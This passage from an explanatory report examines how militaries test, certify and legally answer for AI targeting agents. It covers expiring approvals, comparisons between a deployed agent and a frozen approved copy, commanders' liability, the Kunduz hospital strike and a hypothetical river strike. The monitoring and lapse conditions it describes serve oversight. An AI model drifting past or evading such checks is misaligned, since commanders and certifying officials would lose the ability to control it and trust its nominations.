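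None of the ten claims is about the people supervising the agents. Richard and colleagues did not assess the assumptions about these people, because that requires experiments with human operators, and because nobody can tell whether operators trust an agent too much until someone has measured how reliable it is. They consider this the largest remaining gap. The gap is awkward for Agent Network because the Pentagon's public case for the project relies on commanders remaining in charge.

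Their only practical suggestion is to record how often operators reject recommendations, and why. If a staff approves 999 out of 1,000 recommendations, the agent may be excellent or the staff may have stopped checking. Planting errors, as proposed for certifying units on Maven, would help show which is true.

### The Pentagon's guidebooks

The Department of Defense had issued guidance on testing AI before it announced Agent Network. Its *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains procedures for operational tests. For testing during development, a different office issued the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February and a companion volume on autonomous systems, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), in September.

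Jordan and Sparrow (2025) presented the February guidebook to testers in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*. Their outline covers AI development, data checking, synthetic data, how much of a model testers can see, and the "concept of employment", which describes how troops will use a system. This last topic matches the study's first claim, since testers cannot define an agent's role without knowing how a staff will use it.

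The Pentagon's testers and Richard and colleagues also agree that one big test before delivery is not enough. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) recommend treating testing as a process that begins at the start of a system's life in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, slides prepared for the office responsible for the guidebook. That office acknowledges in the guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that methods for assessing AI are still emerging and that many AI components have become difficult to test comprehensively.

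Testers can examine most of the topics that Jordan and Sparrow list before a system enters service. None of their headings concerns memory or delegation between agents, which is unsurprising because the guidebook came out 16 months before Agent Network. Richard and colleagues are mainly concerned with what builds up once a system is in service. Drawing on 2025 material from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, they judge that current monitoring tracks data better than it tracks an agent's behaviour. At the river, data monitoring would detect that the drone images had turned white with snow, but it might miss that the agent had stopped consulting the radar. Jordan and Sparrow invited testers to help with a second version of the guidebook, which would be an obvious place to deal with this.

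### Approvals that expire and have an owner

An official cannot settle everything with a single approval if some evidence can come only from use. Richard and colleagues describe the decision to field an agent as "a continuing act". They propose that when testers cannot remove an uncertainty, the approval should state when it expires and who is responsible until then.

The American and British approval rules reopen a case only if someone notices an important change. An expiry date or a software version number would not be enough for an agent whose behaviour changes with what it remembers. The study therefore considers reopening approval when the agent's behaviour changes, for which aviation and nuclear power offer precedents. Another model is American medical-device regulation, which lets a manufacturer obtain approval in advance for a limited range of changes. The study also proposes keeping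 a frozen copy of the approved agent. Testers would periodically give the copy some of the real inputs and compare its answers with those of the agent in use.

For the river-crossing agent, an approval might lapse when:

- the clock reaches 06:00;
- anyone changes the model, a connected tool or the list of subagents;
- the agent and its frozen copy disagree about the most dangerous gun in more than 10 of 100 comparisons;
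- officers find two wrong nominations within an hour.

The third condition can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. The agent may disagree with its frozen copy because it has learned something true, such as where the enemy moves guns after firing. And if two identical copies normally disagree in 8 cases out of 100, a limit of 10 will cause frequent false alarms, so testers would have to measure the normal variation first. Richard and colleagues name this kind of calibration as a main unsolved problem, because nobody yet knows how much change should trigger a new test or a withdrawal.

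Choosing the owner is also difficult, because the leader of Agent Network can find out about a supplier's update but cannot see how a staff in the Pacific is using an agent. The commander there can see how the agent is used but cannot find out about the update. It would make sense to give each condition one named owner. The project leader could be responsible for changes to the software, and an officer at the headquarters for limits on its use. The entrepreneur Illia Pashkov told Defense One that the danger is a confident agent running "without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call".

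The strongest practical objection is delay. Approvals to run software on military networks, which deal mainly with security, can take up to 18 months, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), and the Pentagon is looking for ways to speed them up. If an approval took that long and lapsed after a month, the agent would rarely be available, or officials would start renewing approvals without reading the evidence. Renewal has to be much quicker than the first approval, which means repeating only the tests that a change affects. This is easier when the change is to a tool's map than when it is to the tool's language model.

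MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that people at the command already check the agents' work daily, retrain the agents when necessary and gradually decide which tasks they may do alone. For now, a person remains involved in all of the work. This process is close to the continuing decision that Richard and colleagues describe. But retraining changes the agent, so a good record from before the retraining is weaker evidence for giving it more freedom afterwards.

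An approval can also lapse at a bad moment. Suppose the officers find a second wrong nomination at 04:00, with one brigade across the river and enemy shells falling near the bridge. Stopping the agent may lead to more deaths than keeping it in use. The owner could extend the approval for an hour, limit the agent to nominating guns that a drone operator has also seen, and log the decision and the reasons for it.

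## Legal standards proposed for commanders who rely on AI

Suppose the colonel who owns the approval keeps the agent running at 04:00, and the next target it nominates turns out to be a farmhouse with a family inside. No treaty has a rule for that case. A court, or a general deciding whether to relieve the colonel, would start from the duty to take precautions and the reasonable-commander test, then have to decide how much trust in software is reasonable. Lawyers and officers have proposed several ways to settle this. Most concern the commander's own conduct, but one would have lawyers review the tool before any commander receives it.

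### Three standards for the commander

Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, proposed a standard for autonomous weapons. Miller, a US Army lawyer, wanted to define "meaningful human control", a phrase that many governments and campaigners use and that the United States considers ambiguous. Commanders do not pull every trigger, so he argued that control should mean whatever a commander needs in order to exercise responsible command. Designers would have to make sure that commanders can:

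- understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces;
- limit at least the time and the area in which it operates;
- investigate effectively why it did something unexpected.

Miller's example is a weapon that targets tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for them slightly more often than a person would. A commander could use it only behind roadblocks, on roads far from any town and when traffic is light, and send helicopters with human pilots to the towns. The standard would need little change to suit a decision tool. The river-crossing tool already has limits on time and area, but its mistakes could be harder to investigate. If investigators cannot find out why a system failed, Miller thinks the commander will probably have to restrict it severely or stop using it.

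The second standard comes from the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States developed in 2023. It asks states to ensure that their personnel use military AI with "appropriate care", which is not a term in the law of war. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, suggests a meaning for it. West, a Canadian law professor and former army officer, would ask whether the commander:

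- reasonably understood how the system works;
- authorised a use that was consistent with its purpose and with the law;
- met a commander's legal obligations if it malfunctioned or a subordinate misused it.

West also argues that commanders may not rely on a tool that is worse than their own staff at telling soldiers from civilians in that situation. If the tool is better, the duty to take feasible precautions may require commanders to use it. Results reported in early 2024 showed that soldiers were better than Maven at recognising tanks, so this test would have ruled out relying on the software alone. The comparison is less clear when the staff would have had no time to look at the images.

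A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's education site, keeps the reasonable-commander test and adds procedure. It describes an Australian officer who receives a target recommendation at 02:47 from an ally's model, with a confidence score of 0.94. The officer has 90 seconds to decide and a lawyer has 30 seconds to advise. Neither knows whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, because Australia has not published one for this situation. Until it does, the author wants units to write their own procedures, and offers five examples:

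1. The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identifier and any warning about the data, and the commander acknowledges each.
2. Staff flag a recommendation if its data are of unknown origin or come from an ally, or if the model has recently changed. A flag does not stop the strike but requires fuller records.
3. A second officer must agree to strikes above a set level of risk to civilians.
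4. The lawyer asks five prepared questions, beginning with whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.
5. After the strike, the unit records the model, the score and the checks for a later review.

A unit could adopt these procedures without waiting for a new system or treaty. But a commander can acknowledge a score of 0.94 without knowing how often recommendations with that score are right, and crews who repeat a script every night may stop listening to it. The Army's experience with Patriot drills suggests that units would need to practise with some recommendations they should reject.

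### Weapons reviews for decision tools

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Lawyers disagree about whether a program that only recommends targets needs such a review.

The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argued in 2021 that some do. As Trabucco and Larsen summarise her argument, she applies four criteria:

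- the tool could make it harder for the state to comply with the law of war;
- it is integral to military decisions;
- it provides intelligence that a commander can act on, and does not merely display information;
- people intend it to contribute to harm on the battlefield, and it can do so.

The river-crossing tool seems to meet all four. A program that forecasts demand for spare parts probably would not.

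Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, support a narrower view. They analyse the similar phrase "means and methods of attack" in the rules on precautions. A means is a weapon and the equipment it needs to work, and a method is a way of using it. A tool that advises a commander is neither, just as the slides at a targeting meeting are neither. The tool would arguably be a method if its target nominations went straight to the guns without a human decision. A weakness of this distinction is that an officer who approves each nomination within seconds still counts as deciding, even if the tool has in practice chosen the target.

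Trabucco and Larsen reply to Klonowska that purchasing procedures, which include testing and validation, can address many of her concerns, and that states could add a legal review designed for software that is not a weapon. This approach would avoid the argument over definitions, but it would depend on officials following the procedures, and the Pentagon has recently made some of its own easier to waive.

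Either approach would require further review after purchase. The Australian article proposes reviewing a decision tool again whenever someone updates, retrains or replaces its model. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) explains why this is difficult even for weapons. Weapons software used to stay the same once in service, but suppliers can now update it remotely, which makes it hard to keep the records current. Their proprietary code also limits what the government can examine.

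Companies can also build a tool that no army can lawfully use. Sari and Evans note that Article 36 binds states, so it doesn't cover a product that a company develops independently. The relevant section of Britain's JSP 936 gives suppliers little help with the law, since it has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. The Ministry of Defence may therefore find a legal problem only after the company has finished the product, and then have to choose between redesigning it at great expense and using it unlawfully.

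### Why a tool's mistake is not a subordinate's crime

Miller and West both rely on command responsibility to hold commanders to account. But when a tool is wrong and the gunners honestly believe it, there is usually no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for. A prosecutor therefore has to prove the commander's own fault in ordering the attack. If the river-crossing tool labels a tractor as a howitzer, the colonel's state of mind could fall into one of three categories:

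- **Knowledge.** The colonel knows that the object is a tractor with a family beside it and orders the strike anyway. This is a war crime, and the tool's label makes no difference.
- **Recklessness.** The colonel knows that the tool often fails in snow, sees that it is snowing and accepts the risk. In the Galić case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. On the usual reading, the Rome Statute requires more.
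- **Negligence.** The colonel never asks whether anyone has tested the tool in snow, though a competent officer would have. This may be dereliction of duty under military law, but it is generally not a war crime.

The "should have known" standard can therefore make a commander guilty when troops murder prisoners, but it does not apply when software the commander never examined picks the wrong house. Miller writes that command responsibility could make a commander liable for limitations of an AI tool that she should have known about. This is a good rule for military discipline, but in a criminal court it would usually fail unless a subordinate had also committed a crime. West's test has the same restriction, because it leads to criminal liability only if "a war crime ensues".

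### Honest mistakes and foreseeable ones

The classic precedent on honest mistakes is General Rendulic's acquittal over the destruction in northern Norway, though the judges convicted him of other crimes. It only partly helps a commander who relies on software. Rendulic misjudged what an enemy would do next, which he had no way to check, but a colonel who mistakes a tractor for a howitzer may have a drone overhead that could identify it. The modern standard also requires an honest mistake to be reasonable.

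Sari and Evans apply that standard to a fictional case from a set of "AI Ethics Playing Cards" that the British government's defence laboratory helped to develop. A commander orders an urgent strike on a decision tool's advice. The tool had flawed information about where civilians were, and the strike causes excessive harm. They assess the commander's position as follows:

- The commander could rely on the tool with good grounds for believing that it worked to the standard the law requires. Other people's testing and training could supply those grounds, since commanders need not test tools themselves.
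- Someone still had to monitor the tool in use, because its performance could get worse as conditions changed.
- The commander also had to consider any other information that was reasonably available.
- Without good grounds for relying on the tool, the staff had to check its output themselves, which would lose much of the speed it was meant to provide.

The tool in the story gave no clear reasons and no information about the limits of its data. Sari and Evans conclude that the commander almost certainly broke the law. They write that relying on such a tool without reassurance is "no better than flipping a coin" and could make the attack indiscriminate. A tool that is right 99 times in 100 is much better than a coin flip, but a commander who has never seen its test results cannot know how accurate it is.

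A commander's liability can change after a first mistake because later ones are more foreseeable. In Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, the law professor Chris Jenks imagines a pilot and an AI-enabled aircraft under the same commander. Each mistakes a school for a command post and attacks it. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen these mistakes, the commander is not criminally liable for either strike. If the commander knows about them but sends both out again, and they keep hitting the wrong buildings, the commander could be criminally liable. Miller similarly argues that an unintended action is unforeseeable only the first time it happens.

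This is too simple for a tool with a known error rate. Suppose tests show only that the rate is below 1 percent, and the colonel approves 40 nominations in a night. The chance of at least one wrong strike could be as high as 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. The colonel can foresee that a nomination may be wrong without knowing which one. The law tolerates a similar risk with guided bombs, some of which miss. After the first wrong strike, investigators may find a specific cause, for example that the tool mistakes well-drilling rigs for howitzers. An attack on another rig is then foreseeable to anyone who knows of this flaw, so it is important that the army warn its other units.

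### Whether the law leaves a gap

West thinks fears of an "accountability gap" are overblown. Many people help to build and operate any modern weapon, and the law has never guaranteed that somebody will be criminally liable for every civilian death. If a designer, tester, operator or commander was at fault, existing law can hold that person accountable. She separates malfunctions, which are unforeseeable hardware failures, from errors, which are unforeseeable software failures. Neither is a crime if nobody was at fault. But she argues that a state that fields AI accepts the risk of errors and must make reparation if they lead to unlawful attacks.

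Critics reply that when many people have shaped a system, investigators may be unable to work out who was at fault or prove what any of them knew. Jenks adds that designers build a tolerance for risk into a system before it reaches the commander, who might have accepted more or less risk. In the river example, an engineer's choice of how much weight to give civilian casualties could change which gun the colonel attacks first.

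Jenks discusses a remedy that Geoffrey Corn calls "procurement accountability". Testers would be criminally liable if they knew, or should have known, that a system might mistake a school for a command post and failed to do what they could about it. Even under this remedy, nobody would be liable for a first failure that no one could have foreseen. Jenks notes that the law treats human mistakes the same way, and asks why people should expect more when AI is involved.

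West is right that AI does not exempt anyone from the law. The practical problem, which can also arise without AI, is that many people may each contribute a little to a disaster, and no single contribution seems serious enough to prosecute.

### The Kunduz hospital strike

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Doctors Without Borders (MSF), and killed 42 people. US special forces working with Afghan troops had called for an attack on a building under Taliban control. The aircrew mistook the hospital for that building, which was 400 metres away, according to Central Command's summary as quoted by Gawker. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew had left at short notice without the list.

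U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) includes Major General William Hickman's report, which was ready on 11 November 2015. Later that month General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, told reporters that the aircraft's crew had sent the target's coordinates to their headquarters about a minute before firing. The headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched the hospital's, although a simple program could have compared them.

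Garamone (2016), in the Pentagon news report *Centcom Commander*, lists communications and equipment failures, as well as human error under the stress of combat, in the US attack on a hospital. The officer who authorised the attack had seen neither building and justified it as self-defence. According to PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital*, investigators called the attack "a disproportional response to a threat that did not exist" and concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict.

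The military disciplined 16 people. Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016) gives the breakdown:

| Measure | People |
|---|---|
| Suspension from command and removal from Afghanistan | 1 |
| Letter of reprimand | 7 |
| Counselling | 6 |
| Retraining | 2 |

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the 16 included a general and that boards would review the flight certification of three aircrew members.

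Nobody faced criminal charges for the Kunduz hospital killings. Central Command, quoted by Courthouse News, explained that people typically reserve the label "war crimes" for intentional acts. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch said it was "flatly wrong" that war crimes require intent. An MSF representative told The Intercept (*Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings*, 2016) that armed groups cannot escape responsibility just by ruling out intent.

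The lack of intent made a war crimes conviction less likely, though Galić gives Sifton's argument some support. But the lack of intent does not explain why no one was charged at all, because dereliction of duty can rest on negligence. The number of separate failures may be part of the reason. The aircrew could blame their equipment and the missing list, the officer on the ground could blame the aircrew, and the headquarters had only a minute to act. If they had used a decision tool, each of them could have blamed that too.

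The Kunduz hospital was attacked in October 2015, and CENTCOM (2016) released its investigation less than seven months later, on 29 April. Doctors Without Borders said it would examine whether the American account answered its remaining questions. By contrast, the Pentagon had still not published its report on Minab after nine months.

### Three versions of a strike at the river

At 02:30 the river-crossing tool nominates a howitzer beside a farm. The colonel approves the strike, and shells kill seven civilians. The "howitzer" was a drilling rig. The certificate covers one numbered version of the software, on clear or rainy nights with live drone video. The colonel believes the nomination in all three versions of the story:

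- **Inside the certified conditions.** The night is clear and the software is the tested version. The staff check the video and see neither civilians nor anything that contradicts the label.
- **Outside them.** It has been snowing since midnight. The colonel knows that the certificate does not cover snow but orders no further check.
- **After an update.** The night is clear, but at 01:00 the supplier replaced the model without telling the army. The new model is much more likely to mistake rigs for guns.

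The likely consequences are:

| | Inside the conditions | Outside them | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Probably no breach, but must report the strike and help prevent another | Probable breach of the duty to verify; may lose the post or face a dereliction charge | Probably no breach, unless a reasonable check would have revealed the change |
| Certifying official | No fault if the tests supported the certificate | No fault if the limit reached the colonel | Possible discipline for allowing updates without notice |
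| Developer | Should help to find the cause | No fault, unless the tool should have stopped in snow | Possible breach of contract; a crime is unlikely |
| State | May owe nothing in law, but can pay voluntarily | Responsible for the breach and owes compensation | Strong case that it is responsible, because it could have controlled updates |

**If the tool was used within its certified conditions,** the colonel would probably meet Miller's and West's standards. The Australian lawyer's first question would be harder to answer, because the staff saw no civilians but may not have recognised a gun either. If another minute of video would have shown the rig clearly and the bridges were in no immediate danger, the colonel should have waited. If more video would not have helped, this is the case that troubles critics most, because seven people are dead, perhaps nobody has broken a rule, and lawyers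 disagree about whether the state owes compensation for a reasonable mistake. The certifying official would be in a worse position if the 300 error-free trials had come from only ten scenes and he or she had signed without mentioning it.

If the colonel uses the tool outside its certified conditions, the colonel's knowledge of the limit is damaging. Using the tool in snow could still be lawful, because a certificate is not a law. If shells were falling on the bridge and a scout had confirmed the gun, the colonel could defend the decision by citing the scout's report. Without any such check, the colonel fails West's second test, and the comparison with a coin is fairer because nobody has measured how often the tool is right in snow. A war crimes conviction would still depend on whether the court accepted recklessness. If the division commander had ordered the colonel to keep firing despite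 the snow, much of the blame would shift to that officer.

The standards differ more after the update. Miller and West both ask what the commander knew or could reasonably have found out, so they would probably excuse the colonel if the change was invisible. Under the Australian procedure, the operator would have read out the model's identifier. If it no longer matched the certificate, the colonel would have known that the tests did not apply, and going ahead without another check would have been as hard to defend as in the snow. The procedure works only if the supplier changes the identifier whenever it changes the model.

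The official who let the supplier update the tool remotely is easier to blame than the colonel. In the United States, NSPM-11 already requires agencies to prevent material changes without the government's knowledge and approval. The developer is harder to prosecute. Sari and Evans note that in Britain, company staff can be criminally liable for aiding a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions, but a careless update falls far short of aiding one, and nobody here appears to have committed such a breach. The state could argue that its colonel made a reasonable mistake, but the duty to do everything feasible falls on the state's forces as a whole, and they had chosen a tool that a company could change during a battle.

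### Whether a certificate protects the commander

A certificate can protect a commander who stays within its conditions, because it is evidence that relying on the tool was reasonable, but it does not give immunity. Miller argues that commanders have a duty to seek out reasonably available information, so they cannot rely on an assurance from above that they have reason to doubt. If headquarters overstated the tool's reliability, he would consider disciplining the higher commander for failing to train subordinates properly. The lower commander could also be at fault if she should have known better.

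The certificate also raises the standard expected of commanders, because a commander who has received a written limit cannot credibly claim not to have known about it. Trabucco and Larsen expect accurate tools to increase the demand for certainty in general, which could make some commanders too cautious and others too trusting. On West's view, a commander could be at fault for ignoring a tool that had outperformed the staff in tests.

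Some of the blame can move to the official who signs the certificate, but the consequences for that official are currently uncertain. Procurement accountability would make them more serious, but a tester who could go to prison for missing a fault might refuse to sign anything, or might certify the tool only under narrow conditions, such as clear nights with no farm machinery within five kilometres. Almost every real operation would then fall outside the certificate, and the commander would carry the whole risk again. Officials would have less reason to write such a certificate if they were punished for hiding bad results or signing without reading them, but not for honestly missing a fault.
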